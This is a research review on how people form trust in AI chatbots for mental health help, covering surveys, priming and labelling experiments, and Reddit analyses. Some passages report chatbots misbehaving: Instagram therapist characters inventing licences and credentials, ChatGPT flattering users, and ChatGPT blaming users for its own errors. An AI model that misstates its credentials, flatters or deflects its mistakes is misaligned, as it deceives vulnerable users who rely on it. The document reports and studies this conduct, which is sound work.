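Personal use looks much less common when measured by messages instead of people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. This is compatible with the surveys, because someone who sends hundreds of messages about work and three about a divorce counts as a personal user in a poll but barely raises the share of messages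 that are personal.

Young people's use of chatbots for mental health advice is growing quickly. About 12% of Americans aged 12 to 21 used them this way in 2025 (Dolan, 2025, *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots*). A year later, Hao Yu of Harvard Medical School and his team surveyed 1,727 people in that age range and found that almost one in five did. Yu told Powell (2026), in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, that most of these users had not told a parent, a doctor or any other adult. Older participants were more likely than younger ones to use AI this way, and girls and young women were more likely than boys and young men. Yu found the rise unsurprising, given how quickly AI is spreading and how much more common mental health problems have become among the young. He said that only half of those who need treatment receive it.

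People in distress use AI for support more often than others. In Hadar Shoval's survey, 47% of those who reported severe distress did so, according to Avi Blizovsky's December 2026 report for the Israeli science site Hayadan. In a US survey of 499 people with ongoing mental health conditions, all of whom had used language models, the figure was 48.7%. AI PSYCH Portal, a website that presents both datasets, warns against comparing them directly because the researchers selected their participants so differently.

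Distress gives people a reason to try any source of help, including ones they doubt, so these figures don't show that distressed people think more highly of AI. The figures do mean that many users are more unwell than the participants in some of the trials, such as the comparison of ChatMind with ChatGPT, which excluded psychiatric patients.

### What satisfied users can and cannot judge

In June 2026, Pew surveyed 3,488 US adults about chatbots and health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Of these users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too or not at all helpful.

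This result is impressive, but it concerns health information in general. People's reasons for using chatbots included understanding lab results and learning more about a doctor's diagnosis. A user can tell whether an explanation of a blood test was clear and quick, but usually can't tell whether it was right. That matters more for some uses, such as diagnosing symptoms, which a quarter of all adults used chatbots to do, and helping decide whether to see a doctor, which 15% did. Someone wrongly advised not to see a doctor may find the advice very helpful until the illness gets worse.

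Ratings seem to be lower for emotional matters. NEWSru.co.il (2026), a Russian-language Israeli news site, reported on a study in which nearly half of those who used AI for mental health support were dissatisfied with the advice. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a poll of 496 Americans, 10% said talking to chatbots had made them less lonely, 5% said it had made them lonelier, 45% noticed no change, and 40% had never talked to one. So about three-quarters of users noticed no effect, which is unsurprising if most used chatbots for practical tasks such as finding recipes or writing emails.

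People may also fail to notice a real effect of using AI. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group and spent more time with people, although 84.4% of participants said they mostly used AI for productivity. Some asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. A user who likes ChatGPT's help with a spreadsheet has no obvious way of noticing that it replaced a conversation with a colleague.

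### Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt?

The same Pew survey asked about belief more directly by having participants judge whether AI chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) gives the results below. Each cell shows the percentages who answered "hurt", "help" and "not sure", in that order. Most of the rest said that chatbots do neither.

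| Group | Loneliness | Depression | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 39 / 19 / 27 | 36 / 17 / 33 | 29 / 22 / 31 |
| Aged 18–29 | 49 / 23 / 15 | 41 / 23 / 20 | 32 / 30 / 21 |
| Aged 30–49 | 40 / 23 / 25 | 36 / 20 / 30 | 28 / 25 / 29 |
| Aged 50–64 | 36 / 19 / 29 | 34 / 15 / 35 | 29 / 20 / 32 |
| Aged 65 and over | 32 / 11 / 40 | 32 / 8 / 46 | 27 / 13 / 44 |
| White | 43 / 16 / 28 | 39 / 14 / 34 | 31 / 19 / 33 |
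| Hispanic | 35 / 23 / 26 | 31 / 22 / 32 | 28 / 26 / 28 |
| Black | 30 / 21 / 34 | 25 / 16 / 40 | 21 / 23 / 36 |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 25 / 37 / 22 | 26 / 30 / 27 | 21 / 34 / 25 |

Adults under 30 were the most likely to answer "hurt", and Kikuchi and colleagues describe younger adults as largely pessimistic. But adults under 30 were also among the most likely to answer "help", because so few of them were unsure. Among people who gave one of these two answers, those under 30 were less negative than those aged 65 and over. For depression, 36% of the younger group said that chatbots help, compared with 20% of the older group. For stress, the figures were 48% and 33%.

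The public expects worse results from chatbots for depression than trials have found. Therabot and Kai relieved depression more than a waiting list did, and in one small trial ordinary ChatGPT relieved it more than no treatment did. A person with mild depression who refuses a well-tested chatbot because they believe chatbots "hurt" may be showing undertrust.

That conclusion needs care, however, because the question covers every chatbot and everyone who uses one. A person could know that chatbots often relieve mild depression and still answer "hurt" because of reports of suicides. Nobody has good evidence on the overall balance of benefit and harm, so it seems reasonable that a third of Americans said they were unsure. The question also doesn't separate easing low mood from recognising an emergency, so the survey can't show whether people underestimate chatbots' ability to ease low mood while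 overestimating their ability to recognise an emergency.

### How scepticism and heavy use can coexist

The apparent conflict between the two Pew results may arise partly because they describe different people. About 32% of all adults use chatbots for health and find them at least somewhat helpful (95% of the 34% who use them), while 36% think chatbots do more to hurt than help people with depression. These two groups could be entirely separate. Adults who are more excited than concerned about AI are more likely to use chatbots for health (60%) than those who are more concerned (21%).

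McClain (2026) reports in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for them personally. Yet they are also more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support.

One explanation is that people judge others differently from themselves. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes a May 2026 Elon University poll in which 69% said that AI would weaken bonds between people. Half were not confident that most people would use AI appropriately and effectively, and only 15% were confident. Yet most people were generally positive about their own use, and some of the benefits they reported were personal, such as better advice than family or friends might have given. Pew's question about loneliness and depression was likewise about "people who use them", so respondents may have imagined someone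 more vulnerable than themselves.

Believing that chatbots are risky for other people does little to stop someone from overtrusting their own. Hailey, in Armstrong's report, knew about sycophancy, but her precautions only made the harsher answers more convincing to her. Some users do see risks in their own use. In the Elon poll, 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent on language models for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated.

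People who expect little of AI can also have good reason to use it heavily if the alternative is worse. Someone who can't afford a therapist, for example, can use a chatbot without thinking it is as good as one. In the Pew survey, 28% of adults said they used chatbots for health to get information quickly, 22% mentioned low cost, and 18% used them for subjects they were uncomfortable discussing.

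*Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* (2025) compared how students and a national sample of adults saw AI and therapists. Both groups valued therapists for emotional support, the relationship and personal attention, and AI for being cheap and easy to reach. But low cost and easy access did not by themselves predict who would use AI. Expecting emotional benefit and personalised help mattered more, so beliefs about what AI can do seem to influence whether people use it.

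The two groups also planned to use AI differently, students as an addition to therapy and the national sample as a substitute. The same mistaken belief is more dangerous when AI replaces therapy, because no therapist is there to correct it.

### When the computer disagrees with the clinician

The most detailed evidence about what people would let AI do comes from a September 2022 survey of 500 US adults, reported in *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* (Benda, Desai and colleagues, 2024). The survey took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its questions were mostly about programs that predict or diagnose illness, so few participants would have had a modern chatbot in mind.

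Participants were much more comfortable with AI recommending help than with AI diagnosing them. When Benda and colleagues asked about AI acting in place of a professional, 71% were comfortable with it recommending general wellness or stress-management strategies, and 66% with it recommending talk therapy. Only 25% were comfortable with it telling them they had clinical depression, and 21% with it telling them they had bipolar disorder. This ordering is sensible, since a poor suggestion about relaxation usually does less damage than a wrong diagnosis. It also fits later evidence that chatbots are better at offering support than at finding out what is wrong.

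One result looks more like overtrust. Participants imagined having trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating. A doctor runs tests and tells them they have no mental health issue. The doctor then enters their symptoms into a program that is right about 80% of the time but can't explain its diagnoses, and the program diagnoses one. Of the participants, 53% said this would make them question the doctor's assessment, 17% said it would not affect their trust in it, and 27% didn't know whether it would change their view.

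Whether the 53% were right depends on how often the doctor is wrong, which the question doesn't state. Suppose doctors give this all-clear to 1,000 patients and are wrong about 100 of them, and the program is right 80% of the time for both ill and healthy patients. It will flag 80 of the 100 ill patients, but also 180 of the 900 healthy ones. A patient it flags therefore has about a 31% chance of being ill (80 in 260).

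| How often the doctor's all-clear is wrong | Chance of illness after the program disagrees |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 63% |

If one in ten of the doctor's all-clears is wrong, a contrary result from the program triples the chance that the patient is ill. It is then reasonable for the patient to ask for a second opinion, but not to start treatment on the program's result alone, because the doctor is still more likely to be right. The program is more likely to be right than the doctor only if more than one in five of the doctor's all-clears are wrong. A person who reads "80% accurate" as "80% likely that I am ill" is overtrusting the program, but the survey can't identify these people, because "questioning a doctor" covers everything from a polite query to ignoring the advice.

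The calculation also assumes that the doctor and the program make their mistakes independently. That is doubtful here, because the doctor enters the symptoms and has already considered them along with the test results. If the program disagrees only because of something the doctor has already seen and explained, its disagreement adds little. The 17% who wouldn't change their view would then be more reasonable than the table suggests.

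The same participants were wary of letting such a program diagnose them. If it was right 90% of the time, 77% would be uncomfortable receiving an unexplained diagnosis from it, and 58% would be uncomfortable if it was right 98% of the time. These answers are consistent with the 53%, because a program can be good enough to prompt a further check without being good enough to make the diagnosis.

*Differing perspectives on artificial intelligence in mental healthcare among patients* (Reading Turchioe, Desai and colleagues, 2024) compared answers by participants' self-rated mental health. Among those who rated it fair or poor, 62% would question the doctor, compared with 47% of those who rated it very good or excellent. Reading Turchioe and colleagues interpret this as reduced trust in the professional, but it could also be good reasoning. People who already feel unwell have an independent reason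 to doubt a doctor who finds nothing wrong, and they are more likely to be ill to begin with, which makes the program's warning more credible.

Participants also assumed that AI had been checked for safety. When Benda and colleagues asked who had checked a hospital's new diagnostic program before its introduction, 46% named the company that made it and 6% a government agency. Only 3% thought that nobody had. It is fair to expect such checks of a hospital, but the same assumption about a general-purpose chatbot would be wrong, because nobody has approved it as a treatment.

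### Students who expected real therapy

*Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges* (Chan and Tse, 2026) analyses written reflections by 69 Hong Kong secondary school students aged 13 to 17 who were taking an online AI literacy course. The students watched a short video about AI in mental health support, sent emotional messages to chatbots such as ChatGPT, and then wrote about whether they would open up to an AI therapist.

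Eighteen people fully supported the idea and 28 opposed it. Another 16 would use AI for minor matters such as venting, five were undecided, and two took no clear position. Supporters liked that a chatbot is always available and doesn't judge. Opponents objected that it lacks empathy, may not keep information private and can't replace human connection.

Some students thought that AI could provide therapy similar to a professional's because it could "generate more suitable advice". Chan and Tse call this a therapeutic misconception. The label fits because even a chatbot that gave excellent advice could not follow a patient over time or act in an emergency. However, they don't say how many students held this belief, and a volunteer sample from an AI course could not show how common it is among teenagers. People may also be willing to open up to a chatbot without believing that it is a qualified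 therapist. Chan and Tse suggest that the appeal of chatbots in Hong Kong may come more from reluctance to disclose feelings to other people than from confidence in the technology.

In their reflections, some students expected AI to look at personal troubles objectively and give impartial advice. This is a clear case of overtrust, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. Another student, after writing to ChatGPT about heartbreak, noticed that it "would only give me positive reply and advice" whatever the message. Others wrote that ChatGPT avoids talking about suicide and can't see body language. After the same short exercise, some teenagers could accurately list a chatbot's weaknesses, while others had the impression that it understood them.

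### Who expects the most

Asian Americans had the highest expectations in the Pew survey. They were the only group more likely to say that chatbots help people with loneliness or depression than to say that chatbots hurt them. Black adults were less positive than Asian Americans but more positive than White adults. Among those who answered either "help" or "hurt" for loneliness, 41% of Black adults said that chatbots help, compared with 27% of White adults.

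Benda and colleagues had found a similar difference four years earlier. In their survey, 49% of participants expected AI to improve US mental health care within five years. The odds of expecting this were 1.76 times as high among Black participants as among others, but only 66 Black people took part, and the lower end of the confidence interval (1.03 to 3.05) is close to 1, which would mean no difference. Women were less hopeful than men in 2022, whereas Pew found little or no difference by gender in 2026.

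High expectations of AI can be reasonable. On mild depression, the 30% of Asian Americans who said chatbots do more good than harm are closer to the trial results than the larger number of White Americans who said they do more harm.

People with low health literacy, who have difficulty understanding medical information, give more cause for concern. In Benda's survey, their odds of expecting AI to improve mental health care were 2.19 times those of other participants. If 45% of people with adequate health literacy expected an improvement, about 64% of those with low health literacy would have expected one. Benda and colleagues call the finding a paradox that needs replicating, and people who expect AI to improve care may not believe a particular chatbot's advice. But people with low health literacy are also likely to find it harder to notice when a chatbot is wrong.

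## How expectations of an AI therapist form

Surveys show who expects the most of AI, but not what led them to expect it. Experiments can show this by changing one thing, such as how a researcher describes a chatbot before people use it. Researchers have tested descriptions and source labels this way. Most of the evidence on how the conversation itself affects trust comes from questionnaires, interviews and social media posts, which can describe people's trust but are less able to show what caused it.

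### What people hear about a chatbot

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a short description could change how people see a chatbot. They had 310 people talk to a mental health companion for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, they told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about users' well-being, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. The chatbots did not differ between the groups.

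According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of participants told that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told it had no motives, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative. If participants could choose only one of the three descriptions, at most 21% of those told it had no motives can have thought it was caring, so the caring description raised that belief by at least 67 percentage points. By the same reasoning, the manipulative description had a smaller effect, raising belief that the chatbot was manipulative by at least 23 points.

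People who were told to expect a caring chatbot rated its mental health advice more highly, although everyone used the same software. The description set off a feedback loop. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly, and its replies became warmer in response, which seemed to confirm the description. These users therefore had some real evidence that the chatbot was kind, but their own messages had helped produce it. Suspicious users and their chatbots became more negative in the same way, and the difference grew as the conversation went on.

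Half of the participants in each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and half to a version of ELIZA. The descriptions had a larger effect with GPT-3, probably because it generates text that fits what came before, including its tone. ELIZA uses fixed templates, so it can't become much warmer, and its limits soon show. The loop may work differently today because developers now train chatbots to stay friendly even with hostile users. Suspicious users might therefore get replies as warm as those trusting users get.

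The experiment measured opinions of the advice, not whether anyone followed bad advice. Believing that a chatbot cares may be useful, since someone who expects help may put more effort into the exercises. MIT News mentions the researchers' interest in using that belief in mental health treatment. But the same belief could make a harmful suggestion more persuasive.

A description of a chatbot can affect people even if they don't talk to it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how language models learn from data, but one presented the models as machines, one as tools and one as companions. Participants then rated how fully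 language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

The companion video led people to attribute more of these capacities to the models. The machine and tool videos affected trust in the models' output and general feelings about them, but not beliefs about their minds. In a follow-up with 604 people nine months later, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern. They also tested how people used a model's answers to factual questions, and those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. A message about what a model is can therefore change behaviour as well as belief, though the effect on factual questions may not carry over to seeking help with panic attacks.

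Outside the laboratory, people get their descriptions of AI from newspapers and friends. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who used language models for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. One user said he came to see ChatGPT as a possible friend after reading New York Times articles about people who talked to AI characters. Everyone he knew who used it had also told him about "wonderful conversations". Another user reasoned that if Google knows a lot, AI should know everything about mental health. Neither expectation came from evidence about treatment, though six users are too few to show how common such influences are.

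Chatbots can also describe themselves falsely. In 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* reported on weeks of conversations with therapist characters made in AI Studio, a tool from Instagram's owner, Meta. When the reporter told one character about being severely depressed and asked whether it was a licensed therapist, it said yes and listed an invented doctorate, board certification, licence number and more than ten years of experience. It also offered to help the reporter verify the number and promised complete confidentiality. Most of the therapy characters the reporter tried invented similar credentials when pressed. Laws on professional titles forbid unlicensed people to make such claims.

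Someone who asks a chatbot for its credentials is trying to judge how much to trust it, and a false answer keeps them from judging correctly. However, the article shows what the chatbots wrote, not how many users believed it. Some people may treat a character's licence number as part of a story, like its name and face.

### Human and AI labels

Experiments with therapy texts have mostly found that people think less of a text when they learn that AI wrote it. This suggests that people don't simply think too highly of AI.

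*AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine* (Dolan, 2026) describes a three-phase experiment by Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain. They asked 84 graduate students in clinical psychology to rate therapy excerpts for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness. Three excerpts came from real sessions and three from a customised version of ChatGPT. When the students didn't know the source, they rated the AI excerpts higher on all three qualities. When the researchers swapped the labels, the students preferred the excerpts they wrongly believed were human. When the researchers revealed the true sources, the students preferred the human excerpts.

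The text labeled as AI did worse both times, regardless of its actual author. But by the last phase the students knew the researchers had deceived them, and some may have been correcting their earlier answers. They were also training to be therapists, which gave them a professional reason to prefer human therapy.

In *Perceptions of Therapists Identified as AI Generated or Human*, Blake, Berman and Solomon played 300 people two recordings with identical content, both spoken by a human therapist, but said that one therapist was AI-generated. Listeners judged the supposed AI less empathetic and its treatment less credible, and they expected the treatment to be less successful. Labelling a therapist as AI can therefore lower a client's expectations of treatment before it begins.

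Such results could mean that people lower their ratings of AI or raise their ratings of humans. In an earlier study, *Revealing the source* (2024), Jain, Pareek and Carlbring had the same people rate answers to emotional problems before and after learning who had written them. Ratings of the human answers rose by about half a standard deviation, while ratings of ChatGPT's answers hardly changed. A label with this effect could steer someone towards a therapist, but would not correct an inflated view of the chatbot.

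People also respond to who they think wrote an answer. In *When ELIZA meets therapists* (2025), Hatch and colleagues showed participants answers to couples therapy scenarios, written by therapists or by ChatGPT. Healio (2025) reports that participants correctly identified the therapists' answers 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2% of the time, little better than chance. They rated ChatGPT's answers much higher overall, but responded more positively to answers they believed a therapist had written.

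People do not always prefer AI's words when the source is hidden. In *A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy*, raters with more experience of therapy could reliably detect AI in transcripts of simulated CBT sessions, and disliked it, while less experienced raters could not reliably detect it. Yet Florida Tech's *AI or Therapist* summarises a 2025 study by Kuhail and colleagues in which 63 mental health professionals could not tell AI transcripts from human ones and rated the AI ones higher. The results may differ because of the material used. The AI therapists in the simulated sessions talked more, took fewer turns and were more positive than the human therapists, and these patterns are easier to notice over a whole session than in a short excerpt.

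Labels have a similar effect on how people judge general health advice. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg tested this with 1,502 US adults (*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 2026). They told each participant that the advice came from a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Participants rated advice attributed to the human nurse as more credible than advice attributed to either AI source.

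The content of the advice mattered at least as much in some comparisons. In the scenarios about cholesterol and chest pain, half of the participants read advice that fitted common expectations, such as going straight to an emergency department with chest discomfort. The others read advice that Landrum and colleagues considered accurate but surprising, such as treating acid reflux when a heart attack was unlikely. Participants found the expected advice more credible, especially when the risk was high. They seem to have judged advice partly by whether it matched their existing beliefs, which is a poor way to detect mistakes.

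People who were more sceptical of medical authority thought the AI nurse was more competent, and the human nurse less competent, than other people did. Even if people prefer humans on average, some may therefore trust AI partly because it is not a doctor.

These experiments give some reason to doubt that people are simply dazzled by AI, but they don't show that overtrust is rare, because most of them measure only whether people prefer humans to AI. Suppose someone thinks a therapist gives sound advice 95% of the time and a chatbot 85% of the time, when the chatbot's true rate is 70%. That person prefers the therapist but still overtrusts the chatbot by 15 percentage points.

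The lower ratings are not necessarily undertrust either. In Blake's experiment, the two recordings had the same content, so the label should arguably have made no difference to how empathetic the words sounded. But listeners also had to predict whether treatment would succeed, which depends on later sessions they hadn't heard. Listeners could reasonably expect less of a therapist that cannot notice a client's silence or call for help.

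The raters also differ from the people most at risk of overtrust. They judged conversations researchers had chosen for them, whereas someone who confides in ChatGPT has decided to use it and knows it is AI. The results of both kinds of experiment can therefore be consistent. An AI label may put many people off, while a flattering description still raises the trust of those who go on to use the chatbot.

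### A model of trust among users

In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 people who already used AI for emotional support. The survey took place in November 2025 and covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain, Italy, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Participants rated how far they agreed with statements about their chatbot, their trust in it and how often they used it.

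Amat-Lefort and colleagues had planned to measure separately how much a chatbot seemed to understand feelings, share feelings and resemble a person in general. But people who rated it highly on one of these qualities usually rated it highly on the others, so the researchers combined them into a single measure called humanlikeness. Users apparently form one overall impression of whether a chatbot seems human.

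They then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several connected relationships at once. It links users' perceptions of a chatbot to trust and perceived benefits, and links those two to use. Each coefficient is the expected change in one measure, in standard deviations, when another is one standard deviation higher and the other factors in the equation stay the same.

| Perceived quality | Link to trust | Link to perceived benefits | Total indirect link to use |
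|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.486 | 0.138 | 0.235 |
| Personalisation | 0.261 | 0.312 | 0.239 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.153 | 0.263 | 0.178 |
| Bias | −0.111 | −0.297 | −0.180 |

The link from trust to use was 0.348, and the link from perceived benefits to use was 0.476. The last column adds the path through trust to the path through benefits. For privacy, these paths are 0.486 × 0.348 = 0.169 and 0.138 × 0.476 = 0.066, which add up to 0.235.

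Users' feeling that their conversations were private had by far the strongest link to trust. The survey didn't measure whether the conversations were actually private, and a false promise of confidentiality, like the one the Instagram character made, could raise trust just as a real safeguard would. The answers about privacy and trust were also so similar that the two scales may partly measure the same sense of safety, which would exaggerate the link.

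The link between humanlikeness and trust was weaker than concerns about anthropomorphism might suggest. It was strongest in the United Kingdom and the United States and close to zero in Spain and Italy. Perceived bias, such as prejudiced assumptions about a user's culture or gender, was associated with lower trust only in Spain and Italy. Privacy mattered more to women's trust than to men's.

Most surprisingly, trust had little connection with use in some groups. Among people without a college degree, the link was 0.08 and not statistically significant, compared with 0.56 among those with an undergraduate degree. It was also weak among people aged 45 and over. In both groups, perceived benefits such as constant availability predicted use much better than trust did. Amat-Lefort and colleagues conclude that these people "bypass" trust. They saw a similar pattern among people who rated their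 own social status as low, but treat it as tentative because it failed a stricter statistical test.

A weak link between trust and use means that the more trusting people in these groups don't use AI much more than the less trusting ones. That could happen even if everyone in them trusted AI a great deal. People can use a chatbot without trusting it, but the weak link isn't evidence that these groups have little trust. Trust and perceived benefits were also closely related, which makes their effects hard to separate. The analysis left out everyone who didn't use AI for emotional support, so its results don't cover people who stay away because they distrust AI.

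### What a single survey cannot prove

A cross-sectional survey questions people once, so it cannot establish whether trust in a chatbot came before or after the beliefs and habits associated with it. Feeling that a chatbot is private may lead people to trust it, but trusting it may also lead them to assume it is private. Frequent use may build trust rather than result from it. A general fondness for technology could also raise every score. The arrows in the model represent the researchers' assumptions about cause and effect, and a good statistical fit doesn't confirm their direction.

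An experiment can test part of the model. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people had friendly conversations with a chatbot for five days and, in a comparison condition, kept a journal. On average, they rated technology's empathy at 67.8 after the conversations and 51.6 after journaling. Their trust in chatbots was almost the same in both conditions, at 3.30 and 3.25.

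The two studies are compatible, although they seem to conflict over whether humanlike conversation builds trust. Five days of friendly chat made AI seem much more understanding, raising perceived empathy by 0.74 standard deviations, without making people trust it much more. If empathy affected trust as weakly as humanlikeness does in the survey model, trust would rise by only 0.74 × 0.153, or about 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment found a rise of 0.08, and 52 people are too few to distinguish an effect that small from none.

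Other research suggests a larger role for humanlike qualities. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a 2025 review, found four articles on the subject, all of which associated humanlike traits with greater patient trust. *Mentalizing Without a Mind* (2025) cites research in which lonelier users were less inclined to trust AI, although loneliness might be expected to strengthen the effect of humanlike traits.

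In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied trust by collecting diaries and chat transcripts from 24 frequent chatbot users over two weeks and then interviewing them. Participants' trust grew as they became familiar with the chatbots and the replies became more personal, and because they felt in control of the conversation. The chatbots' consistently personalised, positive and persuasive language seemed to encourage trust and to discourage users from remembering that they were talking to a machine trained to converse. Most participants were young and British, and none were taking medication for their mental health, so the study provides little evidence about people who are seriously ill.

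### How agreement can look like accuracy

Constant positivity can turn into sycophancy, which can create trust because users often have only their own opinion to check a reply against. Suppose a user has ten disputes with colleagues and is right in six. A chatbot that always takes the user's side is also right six times, but the user, who believed their own version each time, sees ten correct answers. The chatbot is 60% accurate but seems 100% accurate, a calibration gap of 40 percentage points. The gap is largest for people with the worst judgement, including anyone whose illness has distorted it.

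Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user had asked for help with a conflict with a colleague, and ChatGPT replied that the user's feelings were completely justified and praised their bravery. The user later decided that they had read too much into the colleague's behaviour, and that following ChatGPT's advice would have escalated an imaginary dispute.

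Noshin and Sultana attribute such replies to training that favours user satisfaction over accuracy. In the nurse experiment, people found advice more credible when it matched their expectations, which suggests that sycophantic replies could increase trust in a chatbot, but neither study tested this directly. Some people notice the flattery, as one of the Hong Kong students did, and may trust the chatbot less because of it.

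The Reddit sample also favours people who noticed the chatbot's sycophancy, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to it. Someone who took the praise at face value would have had little reason to write such a post, though friends and relatives sometimes described people who had. One wrote about a friend with existing mental health problems who gradually became psychotic over several months of using ChatGPT and circulated long AI-written texts about alternate realities. Accounts like this cannot show whether the chatbot caused the psychosis.

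Some users said that when they pointed out a mistake, ChatGPT told them they had misunderstood. One user got it to acknowledge the error only after having Gemini, Google's chatbot, check the conversation. People normally learn to trust a system less when they catch its mistakes. A chatbot that tells users the mistake is theirs can prevent this, particularly if they already doubt their own judgement.

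### Felt results and emotional bonds

*Like a Therapist, But Not* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026) examined how people in mental health communities write about using AI. The researchers searched 47 Reddit communities for posts from November 2022 to August 2025 and kept 5,126 in which people described using AI for emotional support or therapy, or asked about doing so. They compared several language models' coding of 100 posts with their own, then used language models to code every post for subjects such as trust, results, risks and overall attitude to AI.

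Cramér's V measures how closely each topic was associated with a positive or negative attitude, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.95 for whether the person reported good or bad results, 0.91 for trust and 0.90 for the quality of the replies, but only 0.12 for an emotional bond with the AI. People who felt strongly attached to a chatbot were not much more likely to be positive about it, and some described becoming dependent on it.

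The same sentence can determine both codes, which makes the high figures less impressive. For example, a person who writes that ChatGPT finally helped them sleep reports both a good result and a positive attitude. Trust also came up in only about a quarter of the posts with a clear attitude. The low figure for emotional bond is more informative, because the same overlap should have raised it too.

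Trust based on feeling better may be misplaced, because people are poor judges of what made them feel better. The waiting-list group in the Therabot trial also became less depressed, without using Therabot. Someone who starts using ChatGPT and would have improved anyway could easily credit it for the improvement and trust it more.

Of the 1,280 posts that compared AI with a therapist, half said AI was worse, 37% said it complemented therapy and 13% said it was better. About half of all the posts mentioned some risk or limitation. These proportions are evidence that most users do not mistake chatbots for therapists, but the posters chose to write in mental health forums, and opinion may differ elsewhere. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite an analysis of TikTok that found largely positive discussion of language models as an emotional outlet and even as a substitute therapist.

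People can also know what a chatbot is and still expect it to behave like a friend. In the interviews by Tang and colleagues, two participants revealed this expectation when a chatbot refused to continue. One, who regarded the model as a tool, felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help during an online conflict. The man who had come to see ChatGPT as a friend was angry that it would limit their conversation at all. Both had come to expect loyalty before the refusal, and good conversations had strengthened that expectation.

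The professionals in the study worried about this mismatch. One pointed out that the boundaries between clinicians and patients took a long time to develop, partly in response to abuse, and that no comparable boundaries exist when the same system may act as doctor, romantic partner and financial adviser. Users therefore have to guess what they are entitled to expect from the chatbot. A questionnaire asking whether chatbots are as good as therapists would miss this kind of overtrust, because the participant who felt betrayed would probably have answered no.

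### Four routes to therapeutic misconception

Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, argue that misleading marketing, a feeling of alliance with the chatbot, bias in its design and a false sense of autonomy can each lead users to believe they are receiving real therapeutic care.

The main example is an invented patient, Jane, who loses her job and can no longer afford weekly therapy. Her therapist offers her a cheap chatbot that monitors her mood and provides some CBT. The therapist explains that it is meant to support her existing treatment. Jane grows to trust the chatbot and tells it things she never told the therapist. When she becomes suicidal, it gives her exercises and helpline numbers and alerts the therapist, as designed. Jane is disappointed because she had expected the care she used to get in person.

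The case resembles the original problem in research ethics, where patients assume a study must be good for them because their doctor suggested it. Jane may have extended her trust in her therapist to the chatbot in the same way. But she is fictional, so her story explains how a misconception might arise but is not evidence that one does.

Marketing has the best experimental support of the four. In experiments, one sentence describing a chatbot as caring changed what most people believed about it and how they rated its advice, and a short video changed beliefs about what language models can feel and intend. Real advertising is often less direct. *Waiting for a digital therapist* notes that Woebot's website called the chatbot an "ally" and avoided calling it a therapist, but also advertised that it had no appointments or waiting rooms, which invites comparison with visiting a therapist rather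 than reading a self-help book. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon add that companies mention the experts who helped build a product, although expert involvement doesn't prove that the product works. The experiments didn't test advertisements like these or ask participants whether they thought they were receiving therapy.

The evidence for alliance is mixed. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon cite a study in which users felt that Woebot was a real person who showed concern, even though it reminded them that it wasn't. The five-day experiment found that friendly conversation made AI seem more empathetic, but not that it raised trust. The Reddit posts suggest that users can feel a strong bond with an AI and still think poorly of the results. An alliance may therefore lead people to expect loyalty and understanding without convincing them that the treatment is good.

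Bias can make users' expectations of a chatbot wrong, but unlike the other routes, it doesn't create those expectations. A chatbot trained mostly on data from one population may give worse advice to everyone else, so users outside that population would overtrust it if they expected the same quality. In the survey by Amat-Lefort's team, users who perceived more bias trusted their chatbot less. Overtrust is therefore mainly a risk when users don't notice the bias, and none of the experiments on descriptions or labels examined unnoticed bias.

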